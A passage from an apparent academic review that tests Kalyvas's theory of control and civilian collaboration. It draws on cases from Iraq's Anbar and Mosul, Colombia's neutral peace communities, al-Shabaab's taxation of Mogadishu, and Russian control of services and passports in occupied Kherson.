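These disputes matter more for military policy than for a theory of collaboration. Neither Biddle and colleagues nor Lindsay and Long think the tribes could have beaten al-Qaeda alone, and both accept that American forces helped them survive, but they disagree about how many troops that took. The larger gap is the lack of direct evidence about motives. The officers Biddle and colleagues interviewed could describe what the Sunnis did but knew only second-hand why they did it. Biddle and colleagues show that the insurgents had not been beaten when they changed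 sides, since violence in the 38 areas still averaged 97 percent of its pre-surge level, but they cannot rule out that many joined because they expected to lose.

### Civilian deaths and later attacks

Unlike the tribes, which could organise armed revolts, most Iraqis could only choose whether to tell soldiers what they knew. Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), looked for evidence of this choice in weekly figures for Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. They expected people to share less information with the coalition after it killed civilians, which would make it easier for insurgents to attack. They also expected people to share more after insurgents killed civilians, which would reduce attacks.

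They counted only civilians killed in the course of fighting, leaving out sectarian murders. Whether a ricochet or shrapnel hits someone in a given week is largely luck, so they argue that changes in these deaths are close to random after accounting for other differences between districts.

The results matched their expectations. Ten more civilian deaths caused by insurgents were associated with 0.17 fewer attacks per 100,000 people the following week, while ten more caused by the coalition were associated with 0.03 more attacks. Iraq averaged roughly two attacks a week per 100,000 people over the period, so the first effect is modest and the second is tiny. In a 2010 draft, Condra and Shapiro reported that the effects lasted less than four weeks.

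The reaction was clearest in cities and in districts where Sunnis and Shia lived together. In Sunni districts, including Anbar's, the main estimates are too uncertain to show a reaction to either side, so they cannot establish whether al-Qaeda's killing of civilians turned Anbar against it. Condra and Shapiro suggest that political loyalties softened people's reactions, much as Afghan men in Pashtun areas blamed the Taliban less than foreign troops for similar harm.

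An earlier paper that shared two authors with this one seems to weaken the result. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found a long-run rise in attacks after civilian deaths in Afghanistan, but no similar reaction in Iraq. However, a search for a long-run pattern could have missed an effect that faded within a month.

The number of attacks is also an indirect measure of informing. Insurgents might attack less after killing bystanders because they are lying low or have used up their bombs. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* uses a more direct measure, the tips that Iraqis gave the coalition, and finds a robust link between indiscriminate violence and informing. This is some of the most direct evidence from any of these wars that civilians respond to how armed groups treat them.

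### Why armed groups prey on civilians

If armed groups lose information and allies when they mistreat people, al-Qaeda's behaviour in Anbar looks like a blunder. Kalyvas reviews two explanations for why groups make this mistake.

Jeremy Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* (2007) argues that recruitment shapes how rebel groups treat civilians. A group with plenty of money can pay its members straight away, so it attracts opportunists, whom he calls consumers. They rob and kill civilians, even if the group's leaders never planned it. A poor group can offer only a cause or a shared identity, so it attracts committed people willing to wait for their reward, whom he calls investors. It has to cooperate with villagers and shows more restraint. Macartan Humphreys and Weinstein found support for a version of this argument in Sierra Leone.

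Claire Metelits's *Inside Insurgency* (2010) looks instead at competition. Insurgents who alone control a district's resources can treat people well, because they expect to go on living off them. When a rival appears, they become more coercive to hold on to what they have. Kalyvas notes that she relies more on anecdotes than systematic data.

Al-Qaeda in Iraq fits neither account well. It took smuggling money, as Weinstein might expect, but many of its members were religious militants willing to die, unlike the opportunistic recruits he calls consumers. Metelits's argument better fits the killings of January 2006, which began soon after the People's Council broke away. Kalyvas's model also predicts them, because an armed group that fears losing a province has to punish the first defectors to deter others. Neither argument explains why al-Qaeda had earlier seized the smuggling income, which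 created the rivals it later killed.

The Mahdi Army is a problem for Metelits's argument, because its secure hold on Shia civilians in Baghdad made it treat them worse. It began partly as a defence against Sunni attacks. According to Biddle and colleagues, it became more predatory as it realised it could exploit the Shia civilians who depended on it, who could not leave because they had nobody else to protect them. Once the Sunni threat receded, they needed the militia less and its popularity fell. This fits the Mozambican man's remark that two armed forces each have to take some care.

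### Under the Islamic State

American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011. The Iraqi government had promised the Sons of Iraq jobs but found work for only some of them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq had by then become the organisation that later called itself the Islamic State. Its fighters took Fallujah in January 2014 and Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, that June.

The tribes that had turned on al-Qaeda were now vulnerable. In autumn 2014 the Islamic State captured the Anbar town of Hit and killed hundreds of members of the Albu Nimr tribe, who had fought it for months and complained that Baghdad sent them too few weapons. Ten years after its first revolt, the tribe again had no ally strong enough to protect it.

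In Mosul the group ran courts, police and a tax system. It kept water, electricity and rubbish collection running largely by ordering municipal staff to keep working, and Baghdad went on paying many of their salaries until mid-2015. Former policemen and soldiers could register their "repentance", although the group later killed many of them. Christians, Yazidis and Shia had no safe way to submit, and most who could flee did. Many Sunnis stayed, some because they approved of the new rulers or despised the old army, others because they had homes, jobs or elderly parents there. The group soon made leaving difficult and dangerous, so the number who stayed is a poor measure of support.

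Cooperation shifted toward the government as Iraqi forces advanced. In Anbar, Sunni tribesmen joined the campaign and helped hold recaptured towns. In Mosul, some residents telephoned the army with the positions of fighters, although the Islamic State executed people it caught with phones or SIM cards. In the last months of the battle, its gunmen shot families trying to reach government lines. Some of the informers had probably hated the group since 2014 and waited until their information could help remove it. Others may have worked with it for as long as it looked likely to stay, and would have started informing at about the same time.

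## Colombia: communities that refused every armed group

In Mosul, most people who hated the Islamic State hid it until the army came near. In two farming districts of Colombia, unarmed residents openly told every armed group that they would help none of them. Kalyvas's model allows for fence-sitting, in which a person quietly avoids committing to either side, but it does not predict that a whole community would refuse in public and survive.

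The Colombian war began in the 1960s. The main insurgents were two left-wing guerrilla organisations, the FARC and the smaller ELN. They fought the army and right-wing paramilitary groups. The paramilitaries took money from landowners and drug traffickers and often worked with the army, so they belong on the incumbent side. The FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016, but several other groups kept fighting.

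### The association on the Carare river

*El orden desarmado* (Aguilera Peña, Restrepo Castañeda and Vargas Castillo), the official history of the conflict along the Carare river in Santander, north-eastern Colombia, describes three kinds of rule that farmers there lived under. In the 1970s the FARC grew in influence while its allies on the left won seats on the local council, and farmers joined party cells and militias. The army responded with checkpoints, curfews, mass arrests and torture. From 1983 paramilitaries from Puerto Boyacá, allied with drug traffickers and parts of the army, ruled by terror. The book uses the word "extermination" for the illegal arrest, torture and murder of members of the left-wing party alliance.

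In 1987 a group of farmers met and considered forming their own armed force, but rejected the idea because the existing armies would have crushed it and treated all the farmers as fair targets. They decided instead to run their own affairs and take no part in the war. Then they went out in motor canoes to find the armed groups and tell them that they would neither leave nor take sides. After months of talks the groups accepted this. The farmers' organisation became the Peasant Workers' Association of the Carare (ATCC).

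The ATCC adopted a rule of neutrality, declaring that it had no enemies and keeping its plans for local development separate from any political project. Its members kept talking directly to the armed groups, publicised abuses and settled disputes among neighbours. Hernández Delgado and Roa Mendoza write in *Experiencia de resistencia civil de la Asociación de Trabajadores Campesinos del Carare* that these talks produced agreements with all the armed parties.

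The groups had some reason to agree. Each group demands at least that nobody betray it to the enemy, and a village that helps nobody can meet that demand for several groups at once. But each group has to believe that the villagers are keeping their word, so a rumour that one farmer had fed the guerrillas could endanger the whole village.

### Checking accusations

Oliver Kaplan, a political scientist who did fieldwork on the Carare, describes how the ATCC dealt with such rumours in *Protecting civilians in civil war* (2013). When an armed group threatened someone it suspected of helping its rival, the association investigated. Its representatives could then tell the group that the accusation was false or, if it was true, press the person to stop. Armed groups in other wars seldom managed such checks. The ATCC's investigators lived in the area and were likely to know of any quarrel between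 the accuser and the accused.

Kaplan ran group sessions with the association's "conciliators" and built a database of acts of violence and of threats that the association had defused. A count of deaths would have missed the threats. He concludes that one would expect persistent violence from the balance of control in the area, and that the association helped limit it.

The method has a weakness because the evidence comes from the conciliators themselves, who probably remembered their successes better than their failures. It is also impossible to know how many of the threatened people the armed groups would otherwise have killed.

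The association could not protect its own leaders. On 26 February 1990 gunmen killed its president Josué Vargas, two other leaders and the journalist Silvia Duzán. Aguilera Peña and colleagues discuss collusion between paramilitaries and members of the security forces in the case, and describe the outcome of the prosecutions as impunity. The association received the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize, that same year. Armed groups stayed in the region after 1994, when coca growing spread there. Kaplan's 2017 book *Resisting War* also covers a later resurgence of violence and the weakening of the association.

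### The Peace Community of San José de Apartadó

San José de Apartadó is a village in Urabá, a region of north-western Colombia near the border with Panama. Several armed groups fought over the village in the 1990s, and most residents fled. In March 1997, after a paramilitary attack, the families who remained declared themselves neutral and founded the Peace Community.

Its members promised not to take part in the war directly or indirectly, and not to give any armed group strategic or material goods. They also promised not to carry weapons or let anyone else carry them where they lived. Masullo (2015), in *The Power of Staying Put*, reports that the families gathered in the almost empty centre of the village because they could still walk to their fields from there. One of them told him they feared never getting their land back if they left. Others stayed because they had no money to leave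 or nowhere to go.

This rule was stricter on the armed groups than the ATCC's, since it barred armed men, including soldiers and police, from the community's land. Both sides killed members. In October 1997, seven months after the declaration, the FARC killed three, including a member of the community's governing council. On 21 February 2005, soldiers and paramilitaries killed eight, four of them children. Amnesty International later put the number of members killed or disappeared since 1997 at more than 200.

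The details of the October 1997 killings are still disputed. In November 2025 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court that deals with crimes committed during the war, issued an order that mentioned two victims and recorded the FARC's claim that it had attacked farmers outside the community. In *Threats and Controls Dressed Up as Peace Dialogs*, a statement of March 2026, the Peace Community of San José de Apartadó says there were three victims and calls the FARC's claim a lie.

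### San José since 2024

The strongest armed group in Urabá today is the Gaitanista Self-Defense Forces, or Gulf Clan, which grew out of the paramilitaries and is the country's largest drug-trafficking organisation. On 18 March 2024 Gustavo Petro, then president, visited the town of Apartadó and spoke in support of the Peace Community. The next day Nalleley Sepúlveda, a 30-year-old mother of three, and 14-year-old Edinson David were murdered. Tamera's *Defend the Sacred Alliance*, a statement by an allied group, reports that the community sees the killings as the paramilitaries' response to the visit. The community says that by March 2026 the authorities had made no serious progress in finding the killers.

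The state formally apologised to the community on 5 June 2025. According to Sur's *Presidente Petro admitió que el acto de perdón a comunidad de paz*, President Petro called the ceremony "somewhat hypocritical" because the army command, Congress and the senior judges were absent.

The community's March 2026 statement describes how the armed group governs everyone else in the district. In January the group banned farmers from buying, selling or slaughtering cattle, and in some cases made buyers and sellers register their personal details. In February its commanders summoned residents to compulsory meetings and fined some of them. The community writes that people feel they must obey to survive, which is almost exactly what Kalyvas would expect.

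The members of the Peace Community live among these people and still refuse to cooperate with any armed group. According to the statement, paramilitaries told residents in October 2025 that they had not yet killed the community's members only "because we are still in dialogs with the government". The community heard this second-hand and has an interest in publicising threats. If the report is accurate, the group is holding back at least partly because killing the members would damage its negotiations. The presence of foreign volunteers would make such killings more damaging to the group. Peace Brigades International, whose members accompany people at risk of attack, has been with the community since 1999, according to PBI-Canada's *PBI-Colombia accompanies Peace Community of San José de Apartadó* (2024).

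The same group also threatens people outside the community who draw attention to it. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *4 local journalists threatened by Colombia's largest drug-trafficking group* (2026) reported that its members threatened four journalists in Apartadó on 31 July 2026.

### Why some communities refuse

Masullo attributes the Peace Community to residents' preference for noncooperation and their capacity to act on it. They preferred noncooperation because armed groups were killing people almost every day, and a resident travelling to Apartadó could not be sure of coming back. Their capacity came from existing leaders, earlier experience of acting together, and support from churches and Colombian and foreign organisations.

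The preference for refusing every armed group fits Kalyvas's reasoning better than it might seem. He argues that people collaborate with a ruler who can protect them, but in San José in 1997 nobody could. Kalyvas and Kocher made a similar point about joining rebels, arguing that staying passive has little advantage if passive people die anyway. If helping any group, or quietly helping none, was about as dangerous as refusing in public, refusal no longer required extraordinary courage, although members still needed to trust one another to keep the rule.

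In *Rebelocracy* (2016), Ana Arjona examines how much of local life an armed group takes over once it rules a place. She starts from the fact that war zones are often orderly. A group that expects to stay usually prefers fixed rules to plunder. Under what she calls rebelocracy, the group settles disputes, regulates private conduct and runs much of public life. Under aliocracy, it handles only security and taxes and leaves the rest to others. Disorder is more likely when a group has reason to think only of the short term, for instance because a rival is challenging it.

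She argues that the choice between rebelocracy and aliocracy depends largely on whether residents already have effective institutions that they respect, above all for settling disputes. An armed group has little to offer residents who have such institutions, and they can organise against it. Residents without them take quarrels over debts and boundaries to the armed group, which gains information and followers by judging those quarrels. The Carare case fits her theory. The ATCC had been settling disputes itself, and Aguilera Peña and colleagues list the armed groups' "offer of justice" among the ways those groups later interfered in the association's territory.

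Arjona's account is consistent with part of Kalyvas's claim. An armed group with full control may get taxes and silence from everyone without deciding who inherits a farm. A researcher who measured only whether people paid would see the same collaboration in villages where the group decides such matters and villages where it doesn't. In a separate article, *Institutions, Civilian Resistance, and Wartime Social Order*, she uses a historical process in Colombia as a natural experiment to separate the effect of institutions from that of the armed group that arrived later.

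### Whether organisation lowers violence

Kaplan (2010) makes the broadest claim. In *Civilian autonomy in civil war*, the dissertation behind his book, he finds that well-organised communities in Colombia suffered less violence than poorly organised ones, other things equal. He measures organisation mainly by the number of junta councils, elected neighbourhood or village committees that Colombia introduced in 1958. This measure is crude, since some councils exist mainly on paper, but they are so widespread that he can compare ordinary places as well as famous ones.

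Kaplan sees two main ways that organisation helps. A community that settles disputes between neighbours gives them less reason to denounce one another to armed men, which was the problem in San Pedro la Laguna. It can also deal with armed groups collectively. *Resisting War*, a summary by the United States Institute of Peace, reports that former fighters told Kaplan they considered how united a community was and what a massacre would do to their reputation when deciding whether to use repression. The fighters had a motive to present themselves as calculating rather than cruel, but the paramilitaries' reported remark about the peace talks suggests the same kind of calculation.

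The well-known cases probably make neutrality look safer than it is. Suppose twenty villages declare themselves neutral, and within a few months armed men kill the leaders of fifteen and scatter the other residents. A researcher who arrives ten years later will find only the five that survived. The other fifteen are hard to trace because their people now live in city suburbs and may never have given their effort a name. Communities that considered neutrality and decided it was hopeless are even harder to find.

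Comparing many places statistically reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If armed groups destroyed the councils in the most violent places, later records would show those places as unorganised, and the lack of councils would look like a cause of the violence rather than a result of it. Kaplan reports that differences in organisation were not simply a result of earlier conflict or of lenient armed groups, which answers the most direct version of this objection. He would still need to rule out other advantages that organised villages may have had, such as better land or friendlier officials.

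Organisation can also attract violence. Stallone and Zulver (2024) write that armed groups commonly threaten and murder community leaders when they want complete dominance, particularly where they compete for territory. When the FARC declared a permanent ceasefire in 2014, killings of community leaders rose sharply in its former strongholds, as armed groups outside the peace process tried to take over. These groups had reason to kill leaders early, because leaders could have organised people to refuse them.

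### Barrancabermeja

Strong civilian organisations did not protect the oil city of Barrancabermeja. *Disorder and Everyday Life in Barrancabermeja* describes how paramilitaries took the city between 1998 and 2003 with the active consent of the state's security forces. The paramilitaries ravaged the oil workers' union and broke up a dense network of neighbourhood organisations.

The guerrillas had used politics as well as war, and paramilitaries used this to justify attacking unarmed people. Unlike the ATCC, the city's organisations could not easily persuade an incoming force that they were neutral. The left-wing councillors on the Carare had faced the same danger. The paramilitaries also had less to fear from the state than an armed group negotiating with it did.

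Vargas (2009), in *Urban Irregular Warfare and Violence Against Civilians*, studied who killed whom in the city. Some of his results support Kalyvas. As the struggle went on, killing became more selective, especially on the paramilitary side. But paramilitaries also killed selectively in districts where the guerrillas were close to full control. Kalyvas's model predicts that they would have lacked the information to do so, but they got it from guerrilla defectors.

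Vargas thinks the same fact may explain why the guerrillas killed relatively few people in their own districts. The paramilitaries did not need collaborators there, so there were few for the guerrillas to find. This undermines the usual explanation for a low death toll under guerrilla rule, that fear had stopped people from informing, because hardly anyone may have asked them to inform.

Loyalty did not guarantee safety in the districts the paramilitaries already ruled. Besides suspected informers, they killed people for profit, for breaking rules of conduct, or because they considered them undesirable. A shopkeeper who had never helped the guerrillas could still be in danger if he could not pay the paramilitaries.

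Kalyvas cites evidence that, in other wars, one side killed selectively in places it did not control. In the West Bank and Gaza, Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found that Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. They attribute this to Israel's much greater power, which gave it good information in places it did not rule. Kalyvas also reports that Douglass, in unpublished work on Vietnam, found that the government's selective killings were concentrated in contested and partly rebel-held areas. If that finding holds up, it counts directly against the model's prediction for those areas.

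Barrancabermeja also suggests a limit to a neutral community's bargaining power. The ATCC could assure an armed group that nobody was helping its enemy, which was valuable because the group could not check for itself. A group with many defectors from the other side, or with enough money and technology to watch people directly, has less use for that assurance.

### Whether autonomy refutes the claim about control

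In Colombia, the ATCC and the Peace Community refused for decades either to help the armed groups or to flee, which refutes the claim that civilians must do one or the other. Their members knew the risks, and the communities did not give in even though hundreds of members died.

These cases are consistent with the weaker claim that most people, most of the time, help the side that controls their area. Most residents of San José fled in 1997, and most people who live around the Peace Community now follow the Gaitanistas' rules. Public refusal has been rare. Where it succeeded, usually no armed group could offer reliable protection, residents already knew how to act together, and the armed groups either gained something from neutrality or stood to lose something by destroying it. Rubin's work on the Philippines adds that organised communities can influence which group controls them, so autonomy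 partly explains who has control, as well as being an exception to the effects of control.

San José may yet offer a harder test of whether a community's own organisation protects it. The Peace Community began when several armed groups were fighting over the village, but one group now dominates the district, and its members say that negotiations restrain them. In March 2026 the community wrote that the death of a paramilitary known as Gonzalito had stalled the talks. If the talks fail and the group still leaves the community alone, the community's own organisation will deserve more of the credit, but if the killings resume, the protection will have come mainly from outside.

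## Somalia and occupied Kherson: control through payments, power and phones

The armed groups in Colombia could send men into the villages they threatened. In Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia, government forces control the streets, but many businesses pay a yearly tax to the insurgents those forces are fighting. Russian soldiers occupied Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, for eight months in 2022, and Russia also took over much of the internet, phone service, money and paperwork that residents relied on.

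Infrastructural control is power over people through the payments, electricity, communications or documents they depend on. If it could replace soldiers, an armed side could get civilians to collaborate in places it had never occupied. Neither Mogadishu nor Kherson is a clean test of this, because the insurgents in Mogadishu can kill people but do not run the port, the banks or the phone companies, and Russia had an army in Kherson as well as control of its services.

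### How al-Shabaab taxes Mogadishu

Al-Shabaab, an affiliate of al-Qaeda, wants to replace Somalia's government with strict Islamic rule. It gave up direct control of Mogadishu more than a decade ago but still rules much of the countryside in the south and centre. *Commerce under siege* (2025), a study by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), draws on more than 70 interviews with businesspeople, residents and security officials in Mogadishu to describe how the group taxes the city anyway.

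Al-Shabaab makes two main demands. One is zakat, the alms that Islam requires, which the group sets at 2.5 percent of a firm's wealth each year. Every business bigger than a street hawker's is required to pay it. The other is a tax on goods passing through the port. If the goods leave the city, al-Shabaab taxes them again at its road checkpoints.

To work out what each firm owes, al-Shabaab needs to know what the firm imports and owns. Port employees reportedly give it cargo manifests. A property sale is legal only if a notary documents it, and GI-TOC identified five notaries who reportedly share these records with the group. It also identified a junior municipal employee who reports sales of land and houses for a 5 percent cut. Estate agents get calls from people who know the exact details of their deals and tell them what to pay.

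UN Panel of Experts (2020), a report by the specialists who monitor sanctions for the Security Council, describes one payment. Al-Shabaab phoned a Mogadishu trader and ordered him to appear at its court in Mubarak, in the neighbouring region of Lower Shabelle. He found that the group already had an assessment of his earnings and assets. He paid more than $100,000 and got a receipt, and the experts also saw a bank slip for the same amount. The account that received his money took in about $1.7 million in ten weeks.

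Receipts make the tax more predictable. According to allAfrica (2026), al-Shabaab's checkpoints charge fixed rates, a trader with a receipt does not pay again at the next one, and he can appeal to a court. At government roadblocks, he has to pay a bribe each time. Some traders may therefore prefer al-Shabaab's checkpoints to the government's without wanting it to win the war.

Refusing to pay al-Shabaab can be fatal. On 14 March 2024 a suicide bomber and five gunmen attacked the SYL Hotel, among ministries in a heavily guarded part of the city. Callers had warned the owner to pay $12,500, and GI-TOC reports that the owners refused because they felt safe behind the government's checkpoints. But officials often used the hotel, and al-Shabaab had already attacked it at least four times, so the gunmen might have come even if the owners had paid.

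Estimates of the group's revenue differ. Bahadur (2022) based his estimate on tax receipts that a field researcher collected. GI-TOC reports that he put revenue from Mogadishu at about $56 million in the year to August 2020, a third of the group's income. WardheerNews' *UN Report Warns Al-Shabaab Is Adapting Rather Than Retreating* (2026) says UN monitors found that revenue from the city had recently fallen from $12–15 million a month to about $5–9 million.

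The higher monthly range would come to $144–180 million a year from Mogadishu alone. Yet UN Panel of Experts reporting put the group's total income for 2023 at just over $150 million, and a researcher quoted in allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) puts it at $100–150 million a year. The reported fall is therefore more believable than the amounts reported before and after it. Even the lowest estimate for the city is more than twice the $21 million the group spent on operations in 2019.

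### When businesses stopped paying

In August 2022 the Somali president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, declared "total war" on al-Shabaab. The army and clan militias retook territory, and in January 2023 the government froze 250 bank accounts and 70 mobile money accounts. Some business owners in Mogadishu stopped paying the group. They switched off their phones to avoid its demands, or left temporarily for Istanbul, Nairobi or Dubai.

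The offensive had stalled by August 2023, and most of the people GI-TOC interviewed said that payments had resumed. The government's prospects of winning had worsened, but these people still lived in the same city under the same government, and nothing suggests that they had changed their minds about al-Shabaab. The anti-communist villagers of the Peloponnese behaved in much the same way, although there the armies moved in and out of the villages themselves.

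The government also threatened businesses, but they seem to have risked more by obeying it than by disobeying. It threatened to cancel the trading permits of firms that paid al-Shabaab and confiscate the property of firms that worked with the group, but GI-TOC found no case in which it had done so. In late 2023 it ordered businesses to install security cameras, and al-Shabaab bombed shops that complied. Bombs in Bakara Market on 6 February 2024 killed at least eight people. UN Panel of Experts (2025) counts ten more attacks on businesses with cameras in October and November 2024 alone.

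The cameras may have worked eventually. The government-owned Somali National News Agency credits them and undercover officers with breaking up the collection networks. ABC Color's *Desplazados, extorsión y fatiga de donantes* (2026) reports that the UN monitors attributed the fall in revenue to security operations and to drought in areas under al-Shabaab's control. How much each contributed is unclear.

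These accounts may all overstate coercion, because paying al-Shabaab is illegal and a businessman has a strong reason to tell a researcher that he was forced. Bank records show that people paid but not why. GI-TOC found some who dealt with the group by choice. One struggling construction company borrowed nearly $500,000 from al-Shabaab in exchange for 20 percent of the company's profits over six years, on top of the usual taxes.

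Al-Shabaab also depends on territory more than its reach into Mogadishu suggests. Its court sat outside the city, and its checkpoints control roads that importers have to use. In 2025 its fighters advanced to within about 45 kilometres of the capital. The Mogadishu case therefore shows that an armed group can tax people in a place it does not hold, but not that it could do so without holding territory elsewhere.

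### Kherson's internet, phones and money

Russian troops took Kherson in early March 2022. Residents demonstrated against them in the city centre for weeks, until soldiers broke up the crowds with gunfire and stun grenades and detained activists. Russia took over most services after open protest had become dangerous.

At the end of April, Kherson lost its internet connection. Ukraine's communications agency blamed broken fibre-optic lines and a power cut, according to The Record's *Russia reroutes internet in occupied Ukrainian territory through Russian telcos* (2022). Service returned a day later, but the traffic of one local provider, KhersonTelecom, now ran through two Russian companies, Miranda and Rostelecom. Cloudflare's *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine* (2022) shows the change in the routing records.

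Burgess (2022), in the *Wired* article *Russia Is Taking Over Ukraine's Internet*, reports the owner's explanation that every other connection had failed and only Miranda's worked. Some customers thanked the owner for getting them back online, while others rebuked him for using a Russian company. His account is self-serving, but the outage did leave him little choice. About half a dozen Kherson networks had switched by June.

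Kentik, a company that monitors internet traffic, warned that a city with a single outside connection was a captive audience, which put people resisting the occupation at grave risk. The new route also passed through Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014, so it was subject to Russian censorship. When the connection failed again in July, The Record could not establish whether something had broken or the Russians had turned it off (*Internet disruptions hit Kherson as Ukrainian forces advance*, 2022).

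The Russians also shut down the Ukrainian mobile network. Residents queued for unbranded SIM cards with Russian numbers, but they needed to make calls, so the queues aren't evidence that they welcomed the occupation. One expert told *Wired* that Russian forces knew they were at a disadvantage while they relied on Ukrainian networks, so they probably shut the network down partly to protect their own communications.

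Buying a card required a passport, so people feared that the authorities could trace them. A resident whom Sky News calls Ivanna deleted Telegram and Instagram before going out, in case a soldier searched her phone. At home she used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location and gets around censorship. Online searches for "VPN" rose in Kherson in June and July.

The currency was harder to replace. Occupation officials announced that they would introduce the rouble from May 2022, but people kept using Ukraine's hryvnia alongside it. An army can decide which currency banks and tax offices accept, but buyers and sellers at a market can still use any notes they both trust.

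Some residents used their phones to send the Ukrainian army the positions of Russian units, while others gave the Russians the names of veterans and activists. Bombs killed several officials who worked for the occupation. Nobody knows how many people informed for either side. Restoring phone service under Russian control may have helped the resistance as well as the occupiers, because informers on both sides needed a working connection.

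### Passports, pensions and hospitals

Russia began offering fast-track citizenship to people in the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions in May 2022. At first it relied mostly on incentives and pressure on particular people. Ukrinform's *Threats of forcible naturalization of residents in Russian-occupied regions* describes a one-time payment of 10,000 roubles to anyone who took a Russian passport. In Ukrinform's *Relatives of abducted residents of Kherson region forced to obtain Russian passports*, a Kherson regional politician said that pensioners were among the first targets and that detainees' families had to apply for passports to get their relatives freed. Both reports come from the Ukrainian side.

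From 2023 Russia treated residents without a Russian passport as foreigners. In PBS's *Russia imposes its passport on occupied Ukraine*, a lawyer who had left the occupied territory argues that people who got a passport in August 2022 or earlier were almost certainly pro-Russian, and that everyone who got one later was forced. The date is some evidence of motive, but a pensioner who needed the money or a mother whose son was in custody could have applied under pressure in July 2022.

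A March 2025 decree required Ukrainians in the occupied areas to take a Russian passport or "leave" by 10 September. Meduza's *I took a Russian passport to live* (2025) reports that in the weeks after that date, officials barred people without one from clinics and jobs, kept their children out of school, and cut off their pensions and aid. Russia said that 3.5 million people had its passports by March 2025. According to *Russia's Forced Passport Scheme*, a Ukrainian regional deputy had earlier told reporters that officials inflated such figures to get more funding. High take-up is still plausible, because it was so hard to live without a passport.

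The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne describes how Valentyna, a pensioner in occupied Donetsk region, accepted a Russian passport under threat. She had kept her Ukrainian pension through years of occupation. Before the Covid pandemic, many people like her travelled to government-held territory to collect theirs. In early 2023 the local pension office told her that without a Russian passport she would lose her savings and all payments, and that no hospital would admit her. She hesitated until her daughter told her to take the passport. By then the war was in its tenth year, and she had no other way to get a pension or a hospital bed.

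Soldiers and police helped clerks enforce the rules. Human Rights Watch's *Russia threatens Ukrainians who refuse Russian citizenship* (2023) quotes a woman in the Tokmak district who said soldiers visited her home six times to ask why nobody there had applied. They searched the house and took the family's phones for a "security check".

### After the Russian withdrawal

Ukrainian troops entered Kherson on 11 November 2022, six weeks after Russia declared the region part of its territory. Crowds greeted them. The Russians had wrecked the power and communications systems before leaving, so the city had no electricity, running water or ordinary phone service. Ukraine restored its own networks and currency, and for a time people got online in the main square through Starlink, a satellite internet service that needs no local cables.

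Russian SIM cards, roubles and passports had not created an attachment to Russia that outlasted the army's presence, at least among the people who celebrated its retreat. Residents who favoured Russia were less likely to be in the square, and some had left with the troops. The occupation had also lasted only eight months, a short time for new institutions to change people's habits.

Russia kept the part of the region east of the Dnipro river and tightened the same measures there. Occupation authorities declare homes "ownerless" if nobody has registered them under Russian law, and courts transfer them to the local councils. Owners need Russian citizenship to object, according to *Ukraine: Russia Illegally Seizing Property in Occupied Areas*, and late in 2025 the authorities brought forward the registration deadline. In July 2026 they introduced "emergency roaming" on mobile networks in Crimea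 and the occupied part of Kherson region. Chernenko (2026), in *Цензура вместо связи* ("Censorship instead of communication"), treats this as a way to control what people can access.

Some people still refuse to take a Russian passport, even though those without one are denied doctors and pensions. Kyiv Independent's *Russia intensifies pressure on occupied Ukrainians without Russian passports, military intelligence says* (2026) reports that Russian police and security officers raided homes in early October 2026 looking for them. Occupation officials said that during an earlier ten-day phase in June they had opened more than 300 cases and expelled more than 40 people.

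Families separated by the front keep in touch through the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk, VPNs and cryptocurrency, according to dekoder's *KakaoTalk, Krypto, VPN* (2026), although Moscow blocks and prosecutes such contact. These tools help people evade surveillance, but they do not provide services such as hospital care.

### Which paths needed armed men

In Kalyvas's model, control leads to collaboration in seven ways: threats, shielding, recruitment by place of residence, belief that the ruler will last, benefits, monitoring, and by-products that strengthen control over time, such as a monopoly on news. Some of these worked better than others without soldiers.

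Threats worked in both places. In Mogadishu they depended on killers, and the government's paper penalties were too weak to counter them. In occupied Ukraine a clerk could threaten to take away someone's pension, but only because Russian forces kept out the Ukrainian state, which might have paid it instead. A threat also works only if obeying ends it. From October 2022 Russia bombed Ukraine's power stations, causing blackouts and widespread internet failures, according to Cloudflare (2023). The attacks did not bring Ukrainians over to Russia's side, because cooperating would not have restored their electricity, just as people in shelled Chechen villages could not stop the shelling by behaving well.

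Shielding failed wherever armed men could not provide it, and no bank or phone company could have provided it instead. The Somali government could not protect the shops it had ordered to install cameras, and Russia could not protect all its officials in Kherson.

When armies recruit by place of residence, people end up serving whichever side rules where they live. Russia did this through documents. Children received citizenship along with their parents, and a man with a Russian passport became liable for service in the Russian army, the danger that the title of CEPA's *Behind the lines passport to the frontline* refers to. Russia could identify recruits from the paperwork, but it still needed police to make them go. In Mogadishu, al-Shabaab taxed people according to their wealth but had no power to conscript them.

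In Somalia, beliefs about which side would last changed with the fighting, and firms stopped paying al-Shabaab while the government seemed to be winning. In Kherson, Russia introduced its currency and passports partly to show that it would stay. These may have persuaded some people, but Russia's retreat across the Dnipro was stronger evidence of whether it would.

Control through benefits took the fewest soldiers. Al-Shabaab's loans attracted firms that could have stayed away, and the share of the proceeds it gave the municipal employee was a reason for him or her to keep reporting sales. Russia's payments of 10,000 roubles and its pensions brought people in to register. But most of the pensions replaced ones that the occupation had made harder to collect, so they also served as threats.

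Services helped most with monitoring. Al-Shabaab learned what a firm was worth from port manifests and notaries' records, without sending fighters to visit it. In Kherson, traceable SIM cards and rerouted internet traffic made surveillance easier, but soldiers still stopped people to search their phones, probably because VPNs and deleted apps hid so much.

People may also overestimate how closely an armed group is watching them. A resident of a camp for displaced people in the Somali town of Beledweyne told reporters that three out of any five people there might have links to al-Shabaab. A researcher quoted by ABC Color thought this figure reflected fear more than the actual number of informers, and added that the resulting silence was exactly what the group wanted.

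The effects of control on people's beliefs are the hardest to judge. Russia's internet censorship in Kherson did not win over the people who celebrated Ukraine's return in November 2022, but many of them had used VPNs and could remember life before the occupation. Russia has controlled Crimea and parts of the Donbas since 2014, long enough for children to grow up under its rule, and researchers cannot safely ask people there what they think.

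### Compliance and active help

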